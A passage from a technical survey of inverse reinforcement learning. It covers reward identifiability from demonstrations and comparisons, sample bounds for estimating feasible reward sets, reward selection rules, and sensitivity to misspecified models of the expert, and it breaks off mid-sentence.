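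| Evidence | Changes it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or MCE expert | Potential shaping, S'-redistribution and any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Any change to impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and any change to unreachable transitions |
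| Error-free comparisons of lotteries over complete trajectories | The same as in the previous row, and positive scaling |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the same as in the previous row |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible transitions, positive scaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |

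Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the most about the reward because a fragment can be as short as one transition, or even empty. If β = 1 and a person prefers a transition to an empty fragment 73 per cent of the time, that transition has a reward of 1. The comparisons also fix the zero point, because adding a constant to every reward would change the preferences between fragments of different lengths.

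Comparisons of complete trajectories reveal less, because the shaping terms along each one add up to −Φ(s₀), and adding the same amount to every trajectory's return doesn't change how they compare. If the agent in the two-state example can start in either state, Φ must be the same in both, so only a constant remains free. If it always starts in state 1, Φ can have any value in each state, so the comparisons rule out no more shaping than a noisy expert's demonstrations do.

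Unlike demonstrations, comparisons can reveal S'-redistribution. The robot's behaviour couldn't show whether its reward favoured reaching the charger or failing, but a person can show this with a single comparison between a successful trip and a failed one. This removes the main obstacle to using the reward under a different transition function, although the rewards for transitions that were impossible in the old environment remain unknown.

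Even error-free comparisons of fragments may not be enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Suppose an episode consists of a single choice between a safe option with a reward of 1 and a coin toss that gives either 3 or 0. The comparisons show only that 3 is better than 1 and that 1 is better than 0. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 keeps this order but lowers the coin toss's expected reward from 1.5 to 0.75, which makes the safe option the better choice. Asking the person to choose between the safe option and the coin toss itself would show which is better. Such questions about lotteries measure the size of rewards in the same way as the gambles that Amin and Singh build into their environments.

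Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each reveals something the other doesn't. They add that most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity in a fixed environment, so data from several environments may help more than data from several sources in one environment.

The advantage of comparisons over demonstrations depends on what people judge. The theorems assume that people add up the rewards within a fragment and ignore what happens afterwards. Suppose a person also gives credit for how much the agent's position improves over the fragment. If the later position is discounted in the usual way, this credit equals the sum of the shaping terms with Φ = V. The analyst would then infer the shaped reward, under which the agent avoids two actions and is indifferent between the states.

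## How much data does the set take to estimate, and which reward should be used?

Most of the results so far assume that the analyst knows the expert's policy and the environment exactly. In practice the analyst has to estimate both from a finite record, so the feasible set is also an estimate. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many trajectories it takes to find one state-only reward that makes a given policy optimal. In the hardest problems they construct, with n states and two actions, the number grows at least as fast as n log n. But their argument is about picking one reward from a finite list of candidates, so it doesn't show how accurately the rest of the feasible set is known. Metelli, Lazzati and other researchers in Milan have studied how to estimate the whole set.

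### Measuring the error in a set

Metelli and colleagues (2023) compare the estimated set of rewards with the true set using the Hausdorff distance. All reward entries must lie between −1 and 1, and the gap between two rewards is the largest difference between their corresponding entries. For each reward in either set, we find the gap to the closest reward in the other set. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps.

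In the two-state example with state-only rewards, the feasible set contains every pair with r₂ ≥ r₁. Suppose an analyst wrongly concludes that r₂ must exceed r₁ by at least 0.2. Every reward in the analyst's set is feasible, so its distance to the feasible set is zero. But the analyst's set omits the feasible reward r₁ = r₂ = 1, and the closest reward it contains is r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 1. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is 0.2.

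An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any environment and expert, its estimated set is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. When the estimated set is that close, it contains, for every feasible reward, a reward whose optimal policies lose at most order Hε in expected return under the feasible one, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

### How many samples the whole set takes

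In this theory, the analyst can pick any state and action at any step of an episode, and see one next state and one action by the expert. Researchers call this unusually free access a generative model.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues gave the first upper bound in 2021. Their method samples every state and action equally often and needs about γ²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. However, they measured the error only for one reference reward from each set, so other feasible rewards could still be badly estimated.

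The Hausdorff distance requires a close match for every feasible reward. Metelli and colleagues proved in 2023 that for any PAC algorithm there is a problem on which it needs at least on the order of

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

samples. The factor SA is there because each action in each state has its own transition probabilities to learn. Halving ε takes four times as many samples, as with any average estimated from random draws. An error in a transition probability can affect the value of all the remaining steps, which contributes H². The third H appears because the transition function in this setting may change from step to step, so the analyst has to learn it H times. If it stays the same, the bound has H² instead of H³.

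The two terms in brackets have different sources. The proof gets log(1/δ) from a state where one unknown action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good outcome, and the analyst must identify that action. The S term comes from having to learn a whole distribution over next states. A feasible reward contains an arbitrary value function V, so the error in the reward includes the error in the expected next value under V. The analyst could estimate that expected value for a single V without knowing each probability accurately, but estimating the whole set requires an estimate that also works for the least favourable V.

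A simple algorithm, uniform-sampling IRL, achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. In each round, it draws one sample for every state, action and step, then updates its estimates. It stops when its error bound falls below ε. No other way of choosing samples can improve the rate for the hardest problems, although one might help in easier ones.

The two bounds match in how they grow, but their constants are far apart. With ten states, four actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 130,000 samples, while the upper bound for uniform sampling is about 36 billion. An analyst can use the theory to predict how the number of samples needed changes when the problem doubles in size, but not to decide how many to collect.

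### Why one rare action can change the whole set

The sample counts above assume that the analyst knows the expert's policy. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step, one query for each state and step is enough to learn its policy. The policy is harder to learn if the expert sometimes chooses randomly among equally good actions.

Suppose a commuter takes the tram every day, and the choice has no effect on later days. A reward of 1 for the tram and −1 for the bus explains this. If the commuter is optimal but occasionally takes the bus, the two must be equally good, and the closest such reward to the original gives 0 to both. The feasible set therefore jumps by a distance of at least 1, whether the commuter takes the bus once a year or once a century.

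Metelli and colleagues show how the two kinds of error enter the estimate. Their bound on the Hausdorff distance is 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

(steps left) × (transition error + policy error)

The transition error is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities, so it shrinks gradually as data accumulate. The policy error is 1 if the analyst is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action, and 0 otherwise.

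An analyst can't rule out an action just because it hasn't appeared in the data. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume a known minimum probability for every action the expert uses. If that minimum is 1 per cent, the analyst needs 299 observations in a state for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a particular action at least once. If it is 0.1 per cent, the analyst needs about 3,000. As the minimum approaches zero, the required number grows without limit and the problem becomes unlearnable.

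Restricting the form of the reward can create similar jumps even when the policy is known. Suppose the expert chooses an action that leads to state A with probability 0.51 and otherwise to state B, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. With state-only rewards, this choice shows that A is worth at least as much as B. An analyst who estimates the 0.51 as 0.49 draws the opposite conclusion, and the estimated set is again a distance of 1 from the true one. The same can happen, with a distance of at least 1/4, if the analyst requires the reward to stay the same over time. If the analyst requires the expert's action to be better than the others by some minimum margin, a small error can leave no feasible rewards. Such restrictions narrow the set when the environment is known exactly, but they can make the estimate much more sensitive to errors.

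### Learning from trajectories and fixed records

Few analysts can place an agent in any state they like. In 2022 Lindner, Krause and Ramponi proposed AceIRL, which explores the environment by following trajectories from the starting state. Metelli and colleagues report its bound as H⁵SA/ε², again ignoring logarithms. This lacks the extra factor of S, but the bounds are not directly comparable, because AceIRL is judged on reference rewards, as in the 2021 paper, and on average loss along trajectories instead of the largest error in any entry. Some relaxation of the largest-error criterion is unavoidable, because an explorer may almost never reach certain states and so can't estimate the rewards there accurately.

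Often the analyst can't explore and has only a fixed dataset. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) assumes two sets of trajectories, one from the expert and one from another policy that also tries other actions. If neither policy ever takes some action in a given state, even unlimited trajectories won't show where that action leads. The feasible set depends on where it leads, so no method can learn the set from these trajectories.

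Lazzati and colleagues therefore bracket the feasible set between two sets that can be learned. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition function consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. They prove that these are the tightest such sets. If the data cover every state, action and step, both sets equal the feasible set.

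Suppose an analyst in the two-state example sees only the expert, which starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and stays there. Suppose also that the effort of moving gives a reward of −1, and the other rewards are as before. Moving is then worth −1 + 9 = 8 and staying put is worth 7.2, so this reward function is feasible. But the analyst has never seen the agent choose to stay in state 1. If that action also led to state 2, it would be worth 9 and the expert would be making a mistake. The reward function therefore belongs to the outer set but not to the inner one.

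Lazzati and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call "a bitter lesson". When the data come only from a deterministic expert, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. An analyst who insists on certainty must therefore exclude every explanation in which the expert gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, and those explanations are what distinguish a plan from a habit. Learning where just one alternative action leads can restore some of these explanations, if it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

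With limited data, the estimates of the two sets may be wrong. The first algorithm, IRLO, computes both sets from the estimated transition function. The second, PIRLO, shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one to allow for sampling error, so that with high probability the feasible set lies between them. This adjustment adds a term to the sample bound that grows with H⁶ and becomes large if the second policy rarely visits the states and actions the expert uses.

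PIRLO can also check a reward from another source, such as another IRL algorithm or a designer's guess. It classifies the reward as almost certainly feasible, almost certainly infeasible, or undecided on the available data. The check takes time proportional to HS²A log S, so it is practical for small problems. It has been tried on records of highway driving.

### Experts who fall short of the best

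All these results assume that every action the expert takes is optimal, so a single mistake can remove the true reward from the set. In 2024, Poiani and colleagues studied a weaker assumption, that the expert's return is within a known amount of the best possible. Lazzati and colleagues report that their algorithm estimates the set accurately with a generative model, though the number of samples it needs still grows with the number of states.

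In the two-state example with state-only rewards, the expert's return from state 1 is r₁ + 9r₂, and staying in state 1 forever would give 10r₁. If the expert's return may be up to 0.9 lower than that, the feasible rewards are those with r₂ ≥ r₁ − 0.1. The true reward then remains feasible despite a small error, but some rewards that favour state 1 also become feasible. The tolerance has the same units as the reward, so an analyst who doesn't know the reward's scale has no obvious way to set it.

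Lazzati and colleagues also allow a lower limit on how much the expert loses. If the analyst knows that the loss is between 0.45 and 0.9, then r₁ must exceed r₂ by between 0.05 and 0.1. This reverses the conclusion about which state is better, even though the behaviour is the same. The lower limit also excludes the zero reward, since nobody can lose anything under it.

An MCE expert errs in a more regular way, so the analyst can learn faster if the aim is only to find a reward whose MCE policy earns nearly as much as the expert's in the same environment. The analyst can use the log-policy reward. With the entropy bonus included, the return of its MCE policy falls short of the expert's by α times the discounted total of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the estimated and true action probabilities. For similar distributions, this divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the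 estimation error. That error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N visits to a state, so the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With two actions, the average divergence is about 0.005 after 100 visits and half that after 200.

Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². But this loss measures only how one policy performs in one environment, where all shaped versions of the reward do equally well. Estimating the noisy expert's whole feasible set still takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, because errors in the log-probabilities and the transition function affect the rewards directly, without being squared.

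### A degree of fit instead of membership

Learning the whole set becomes impractical when there are millions of states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers handle large state spaces by describing states and actions with a small number of features. In a linear MDP, for instance, the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that this linear structure isn't enough to make the feasible set learnable. Even with a generative model and a deterministic expert, some problems require querying the expert at least once in every state.

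Their proof uses a one-step problem with two actions. The first earns θ in every state and the second earns 0, so θ is the only unknown. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in even one state, both actions must be equally good, so θ must be 0. An analyst who has seen only the first action but left one state unchecked can't tell which case holds.

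The exception hardly matters in practice. If there are a million equally likely starting states and θ = 1, an expert that takes the wrong action in one of them loses only a millionth of a point on average. Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose to measure how badly a reward fits instead of asking whether it fits exactly. Their measure is the return the expert loses under that reward:

misfit(r) = (best possible return under r) − (expert's return under r)

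The feasible set contains exactly the rewards with a misfit of zero. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a misfit of 0.01, while a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a misfit of 1. Neither is feasible, but the first better describes someone who chose the muffin.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, classifies a reward by whether its misfit is below a threshold. It first explores the environment widely enough to estimate the best possible return for any reward it may later be given. It then estimates the expert's return by adding up the rewards along the recorded trajectories, and subtracts this from the best possible return to estimate the misfit. With high probability, this estimate is within ε of the correct value for all candidate rewards at once, so only rewards whose misfit is within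 ε of the threshold can be misclassified.

In a small environment, the exploration takes about H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, similar to the number needed to estimate the feasible set. In a linear MDP it takes about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε², which doesn't depend on the number of states. The rates are the same when the expert is imperfect and the analyst knows the range of the expert's losses.

The measure also has a weakness, because halving a reward halves its misfit. In the two-state example, the negative of the true reward has a misfit of 9 for an expert that starts in state 1. Multiplying that reward by 0.001 reduces its misfit to 0.009, which passes a threshold of 0.01, but the reward still ranks all policies in reverse order. Dividing the misfit by the difference between the best and worst possible returns would fix this, except for rewards that make all policies equally good.

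### Rules for choosing one reward

An analyst with an accurate estimate of the set still has to choose which reward to use in a new environment, where different feasible rewards can lead to different policies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* calls methods that pick an arbitrary feasible reward "best-case", since they are sure to work only if that reward happens to be the right one.

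Economists usually normalise instead, by fixing the reward of one action in every state. For a noisy expert with a known noise level, this leaves exactly one reward. As the rewired example showed, that reward can fail in a new environment if the true reward doesn't satisfy the convention. For an optimal expert, more than one reward remains. If action a earns zero in both states of the example, any reward of at least 0 for moving to state 2 is feasible, as long as the reward for moving back is low enough.

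Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the question the analyst wants to answer. For each possible answer, they find the largest error it could have under any feasible reward, and they choose the answer for which this error is smallest. To estimate how much better one policy is than another, for example, the analyst finds the largest and smallest differences in return that any feasible reward allows and reports the midpoint. The error is then at most half the gap between those two values.

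One example uses a simulated driver with unknown preferences among three kinds of object on a road. From one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories, the algorithm Rob-ReL found that the difference between two policies had to lie between −0.62 and 1.02. It estimated the difference as 0.20, with a maximum possible error of 0.82. The true value was 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error as large as 1.64. Because the range Rob-ReL found includes zero, it shows that the six pieces of evidence were not enough to determine which policy the driver preferred.

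The guarantee holds whichever feasible reward is the true one, so it needs no assumption about which rewards are likely. It does need bounded rewards, which Lazzati and Metelli restrict to between 0 and 1. The finite-data theorem also assumes that some reward satisfies all the evidence by a margin. No reward can do this if a demonstrator must be exactly optimal, because no policy can outperform an optimal one. The theorem therefore applies to demonstrations only if the analyst allows the demonstrator to be somewhat suboptimal.

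If the analyst wants a single reward, the same rule picks the centre of the feasible set, which is the reward whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this centre can lie outside the set, so the rule may pick a reward that doesn't explain the behaviour.

The 2025 paper on centroids argues that planning for the worst case can be too cautious and hard to compute. It recommends the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible rewards. Because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, its average return over the feasible rewards equals its return under their average, the centroid of the set. The analyst therefore only has to plan with the centroid to find the recommended policy.

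The result depends on how the rewards are weighted. The paper shows that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some behaviours much more likely than others before the analyst has seen any data, even though this weighting looks neutral. We can calculate the effect in the two-state example with rewards of the form r(s,a).

| What the optimal agent does | Probability under uniform rewards |
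|---|---|
| Goes to state 2 and stays | 34% |
| Goes to state 1 and stays | 34% |
| Always switches states | 29% |
| Always stays where it is | 3% |

Staying in both states is rarely optimal, because the two states must be almost equally good or moving to the better one must be very unattractive. The paper replaces the cube of possible rewards with a region in which every deterministic policy has an equal share of the volume. It gives a formula for the centroid and an algorithm that estimates it from the expert's demonstrations alone. Equal shares remove the bias among policies, but treating all policies as equally likely is also an assumption, and people's goals may well favour some kinds of behaviour over others.

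### One record, different answers

Suppose the analyst in the two-state example knows that the expert is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state, with r₁ and r₂ between −1 and 1. The expert's behaviour shows only that r₂ ≥ r₁. Now suppose that moving from state 1 to state 2 incurs a one-off penalty of 7.5 in reward. Before the penalty, moving gains an agent 9(r₂ − r₁) over staying in state 1 for ever, so whether it should move depends on the size of r₂ − r₁, which the behaviour doesn't reveal.

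| Rule | r₁ and r₂ | Gain from moving | Pay the toll? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap (Ng and Russell, with a small penalty) | −1 and 1 | 18 | Yes |
| Normalise the rewards to 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9 | Yes |
| Centroid of the feasible set | −1/3 and 1/3 | 6 | No |
| Smallest worst-case error in the rewards | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |
| Smallest worst-case error in the gain | No single reward | 9, give or take 9 | Yes |

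The last two rows give different results because one applies the worst-case rule to the reward and the other applies it to the decision. Minimising the largest distance from the possible rewards sets both rewards to zero, which would make the agent indifferent between the states. The possible values of the gain, however, run from 0 to 18. Paying the toll can lose at most 7.5, while refusing can lose up to 10.5, so an analyst who must choose and wants to limit the worst loss should pay. An analyst who uses the worst-case rule should therefore apply it directly to the decision rather than use it to pick a reward first.

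The limits on the rewards matter as much as the rule. If r₁ and r₂ could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the centroid would give a gain of 12, and the recommendation would be to pay. The expert's behaviour doesn't support one choice of limits over the other.

The choices of the MCE expert from the earlier sections would fix r₂ − r₁ at 1 for every feasible state-only reward, so the gain from moving would be 9 whichever of these rewards the analyst used.

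## What if the model of the expert is wrong?

The analyst can infer from the MCE expert's choices that r₂ − r₁ is 1 only if the behavioural model is right, including its values of α and γ. Nobody knows these values exactly for a real person. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people don't discount the future exponentially, as all three standard models assume they do, and that people give losses more weight than gains. Researchers can also detect differences between human data and data generated by the standard models. Better models would reduce this mismatch, called misspecification, but Skalse and Abate think eliminating it is unrealistic. The analyst therefore needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward.

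### Defining robustness

Let g be the rule that turns the expert's reward into its actual policy, and f the rule that the analyst assumes. If the true reward is r*, the analyst observes the policy g(r*) and looks for a reward r̂ that would produce it under the assumed rule, so that f(r̂) = g(r*). In the definition that Skalse and Abate proposed in 2023, f is robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

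- r̂ is always in the same class as r*, for example the class of rewards with the same policy order
- r̂ would also be in the right class if f were correct
- f can explain every policy that g produces
- f and g are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification

The second condition excludes cases in which the expert's errors happen to avoid the rewards that f does not distinguish. The third is needed because an analyst who assumes that the expert never randomises cannot interpret one that does.

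This definition treats small and large errors in the reward alike. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* therefore replaces the classes with a distance, usually the STARC distance. A model is ε-robust if r̂ always lies within ε of r*.

### Which errors are harmless?

Suppose the analyst assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1, but the true value is 2. The expert then behaves exactly like a β = 1 expert whose rewards are all doubled. The analyst therefore infers twice the true reward, which ranks all policies correctly, so the error does no harm.

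The central lemma of Skalse and Abate says that every harmless error is of this kind. If f meets the second condition, it is robust to misspecification with g exactly when some transformation t keeps every reward in its class and

g(r) = f(t(r)) for every reward r

The expert must behave as the model predicts for some reward, which may differ from the expert's own only in ways that don't matter to the analyst. If it does, the analyst infers a reward r̂ with f(r̂) = f(t(r*)). Since f never maps rewards from different classes to the same behaviour, r̂ is in the same class as t(r*), and therefore as r*. Conversely, if f is robust, we can define t(r) as any reward the analyst might infer from g(r), which is always in the same class as r.

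An error in the model of the expert is harmless only if the policy the model predicts depends on something about the reward that the analyst doesn't need to know. For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy depends on the reward's scale, which doesn't affect how the reward ranks policies, so an error that has the same effect as a change of scale does no harm. If the predicted policy depends only on what the analyst needs to know, any error means that either no reward explains the expert's policy under the model or the inferred reward is wrong in a way that matters to the analyst.

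Models in which the policy varies continuously with the reward nearly always depend on the reward's scale. Suppose such a model ignored scale. Shrinking any reward towards zero would then leave its policy unchanged, so by continuity that policy would be the one for the zero reward. All rewards would therefore lead to the same policy, and behaviour would reveal nothing about the reward.

### What the standard models tolerate

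The lemma gives the following results for an analyst who knows the transition function and the discount factor.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the analyst wants the optimal policies | Errors it tolerates if the analyst wants the policy order |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any expert that gives every action some probability and the optimal actions the most | A wrong β |
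| MCE | Any expert that acts like an MCE expert with another reward that has the same optimal policies | A wrong α |

Even a correct optimality model usually fails to reveal the policy order, as an earlier section explained. It does reveal the optimal policies if the expert uses all its optimal actions, but there is no extra information to correct for mistakes. The model treats every action the expert takes as optimal, so a single mistaken bus trip makes the bus look as good as the tram.

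The Boltzmann-rational model does much better at recovering optimal policies. A commuter might take the tram 40 per cent of the time, the bus 35 per cent and walk 25 per cent, for reasons that have nothing to do with the Boltzmann formula. As long as the tram is the best option, the analyst will infer that it is. The theorem also requires actions that tie for best to have exactly equal probabilities. If the tram and the bus are equally good but the commuter takes the tram slightly more often out of habit, the analyst will wrongly infer that the bus is worse, but will still recommend an optimal choice, the tram.

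An MCE expert can fall outside this tolerated group because it sometimes prefers a worse action. Suppose option A ends the task with a reward of 1, while option B leads to a choice among ten exits, each with a reward of 0.5. With no discounting and α = 1, the entropy bonus for choosing equally among the ten exits is log 10, or about 2.3. The MCE expert therefore values B at about 2.8 and chooses it 86 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that the exits behind B are better than A.

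The policy order can be recovered however the noise level depends on the reward, as long as the noise level is the same in every state. A person can, for example, make fewer mistakes when more is at stake overall. But if the expert in the two-state example is more careful in state 2 and stays there 80 per cent of the time instead of 71, the Boltzmann formula gives a penalty of 1.39 for leaving state 2, when the true penalty is 0.9. The inferred reward still has the right optimal policy, but it orders some other policies wrongly. The STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is about 0.17 in Skalse and Abate's standard version, which picks the reward with the smallest L2 norm in each class.

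Skalse and Abate also describe every error that keeps the distance below a chosen ε. The expert must act as the Boltzmann-rational or MCE model predicts for a changed reward. The change can include any shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, plus a further change of at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times the length of the canonicalised reward. For small ε this is about 2ε, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows a change of about 20 per cent. (The conference version of this result has ε/2 in place of ε, which overlooks the factor of one half in the STARC distance.)

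### A wrong discount factor or transition function

Estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so an analyst will rarely have the right discount factor γ. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or transition function if the analyst needs exactly the right optimal policies. A year later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* showed that even a small error in either does not guarantee similar optimal policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed. However small the error, none of the standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment in which actions never affect the next state.

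The proof uses the earlier result that rewards fitting the same behaviour can order policies in nearly opposite ways under another discount factor. If we judge rewards by a discount factor that differs from the expert's, two possible true rewards produce the same data but lie almost 1 apart, so any reward the analyst infers is at least about 0.5 from one of them. If we judge by the expert's own discount factor, it differs from the analyst's, and the rewards that the analyst considers equivalent are up to 1 apart. The argument for transition functions is the same.

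We can work out how large the misleading rewards must be for an MCE expert. If the expert's discount factor is γ and the analyst assumes γ', any reward of the form r(s,a) that fits the behaviour ranks policies, under the expert's γ, as if it were the true reward plus

(γ − γ') × v(s')

where v(s') is the value that the analyst's reward assigns to the next state. With γ = 0.9 and γ' = 0.89, the error is 0.01 × v(s'). In the two-state example, this changes the best action only if the inferred reward makes state 1 worth over 90 more than state 2, which again requires entries of about 85. If γ' is 0.5, a difference of 2.25 is enough. The log-policy reward has v = 0 everywhere, so it gives the right order in the expert's environment whatever discount factor the analyst assumes.

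The impossibility result therefore concerns what an analyst can guarantee without restricting the choice of reward. Skalse and Abate reply that the problem isn't confined to unusual true rewards. They show in their longer paper that, for every true reward, a very different reward fits the same behaviour, so assumptions about the true reward help only if the algorithm also avoids the misleading rewards. Restricting both the true and inferred rewards to the form r(s,a) removes the counterexamples based on redistribution, and restricting both to rewards for a single transition removes the counterexamples based on shaping. Even then, the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the policy order only if, for every allowed reward, the wrong parameter has the same effect on behaviour as a wrong noise level.

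State-only rewards in the two-state example meet this condition. If the analyst assumes γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9, the inferred gap between r₂ and r₁ is 1.125 instead of 1, only a change of scale. But the condition fails in a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 five steps later. A Boltzmann-rational person with γ = 0.8 and β = 1 values the later reward at 0.66 and takes the immediate one 59 per cent of the time. Suppose the analyst knows that the immediate reward is 1 but assumes γ = 0.95. The analyst then infers that the later reward is 0.85, and wrongly predicts that the person would prefer the reward of 1 if both were available now.

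The transition function in a behavioural model describes what the expert believes its actions do, and this belief may be false. If the expert in the two-state example mixes up the effects of the two actions, it will usually end up in state 1 while trying to reach state 2, and the analyst will infer that it prefers state 1.

### Small changes in the observed policy

An analyst with the right γ and P may still have a slightly wrong policy, because the record is short or the expert deviates a little from the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* calls a model g a δ-perturbation of a model f if, for every reward, the two give policies within δ of each other. A model is safe against all such perturbations exactly when rewards more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. Otherwise, a small change in the policy could make one reward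 look like another that is more than ε away.

No continuous model has this property, for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, because rewards close to zero lead to almost the same behaviour even if they order policies in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate prove that setting a minimum length for the reward, or fixing its length, doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward long without affecting behaviour. In the two-state example, the rewards r₁ = 1, r₂ = 1.01 and r₁ = 1.01, r₂ = 1 have the same length, and neither is close to zero. They rank policies in opposite ways, yet the MCE expert heads for state 2 50.2 per cent of the time under the first and 49.8 per cent under the second.

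The minimum has to apply to the canonicalised reward, which measures how much the choice of policy matters. If r₂ and r₁ differ by at least 0.5, the expert heads for the better state at least 61 per cent of the time. The analyst can then pick the wrong state only if the error is more than 11 percentage points.

Rewards of the form r(s,a) also need an upper limit. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 receives a penalty of 20 for staying in state 1 and 10 for leaving state 2. Swapping the penalties changes each action probability by less than 1/20,000, because the expert almost never makes either mistake. But the STARC distance between the original and swapped rewards, in the same standard version, is about 0.44.

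With both limits in place, the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models are safe against sufficiently small perturbations in any finite environment. This is because the canonicalised rewards then form a closed and bounded set, on which a continuous model can't give arbitrarily similar policies to rewards that are more than ε apart. As the last example shows, the perturbations may have to be too small for this result to be useful. The analyst also needs grounds for assuming that the expert is neither almost indifferent nor almost perfect.

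### A bound under stronger assumptions

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It describes the reward by a list of parameters θ and assumes that the analyst chooses the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely. It measures error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and error in the model by the KL divergence between the true and assumed policies.

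Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the model of the expert can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, then for any finite record and any assumed model there is an expert that differs from the model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence in every state, but for which the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value. Every recorded action is the one this expert was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample. The construction changes the expert's policy only at the exact angles in the record, which have almost no effect on the KL divergence but entirely determine the analyst's estimate. They think such an expert is unlikely in practice, because it would strongly favour one angle and avoid others almost identical to it.

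They rule out such experts by assuming strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability must curve downwards as a function of the parameters, with a curvature of at least c in every direction. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies)

where the average is over the states the expert visits and uses the true reward. Since the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference in probabilities, halving that difference roughly halves the guaranteed distance between the parameters.

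Suppose the MCE expert in the two-state example wrongly believes its actions have the opposite effect 10 per cent of the time. It then heads for state 2 67 per cent of the time instead of 71. An analyst who knows r₁ = 0 and assumes the expert's beliefs are correct will infer r₂ = 0.8, a squared error of 0.04. If r₂ must lie between −2 and 2, the theorem guarantees a squared error of less than 0.1. If r₂ can lie between −5 and 5, this bound rises to about 0.8, because the expert's action probabilities hardly change with r₂ once it is almost certain to choose the better state.

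Skalse and Abate criticise both the assumptions and the measure of error. Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of parameters fits the data best. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but make it because they regard identifiability as a separate issue. The two are connected, because strong log-concavity fails whenever some change in the parameters leaves behaviour the same. It therefore can't hold for unrestricted rewards r(s,a), since shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour. It also fails if the expert's choice in even one state doesn't depend on some parameter.

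*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* calls strong log-concavity opaque and says that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. They do give the intuition that making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't cause someone who already prefers it to vanilla to switch. They also describe a navigation problem in which the assumption fails, and report that it holds for many natural biases in their experiments. In simulated grids and the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and the same was true with demonstrations from real people. These results support the assumption for those tasks, but give an analyst no way to check it for a new one.

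The choice of distance explains much of the remaining disagreement. When r₁ and r₂ are 1 and 1.01, swapping them is a tiny error under the parameter distance that Hong and colleagues use, but the largest possible error under the STARC distance that Skalse and Abate use. Hong and colleagues avoid measuring performance because a new environment can magnify any small error in the reward, and they suggest more robust distances as future work. If the analyst knows that the expert is far from indifferent, a small parameter error also means a small STARC distance, so the bound also limits errors in how the inferred reward ranks policies.

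### Learning from an expert in another environment

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner whose environment has different transitions from the expert's. A self-driving car, for example, may learn from demonstrations in a car that handles differently. The learner doesn't know the expert's transition function. It sees only how often the expert visits each state, and looks for the maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy that matches these frequencies in its own environment. The reward depends only on the state, because the right action for reaching a goal may change with the transitions.

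Viano and colleagues compare this learner with one whose expert acts in the learner's own environment. The returns of the two learned policies differ by at most

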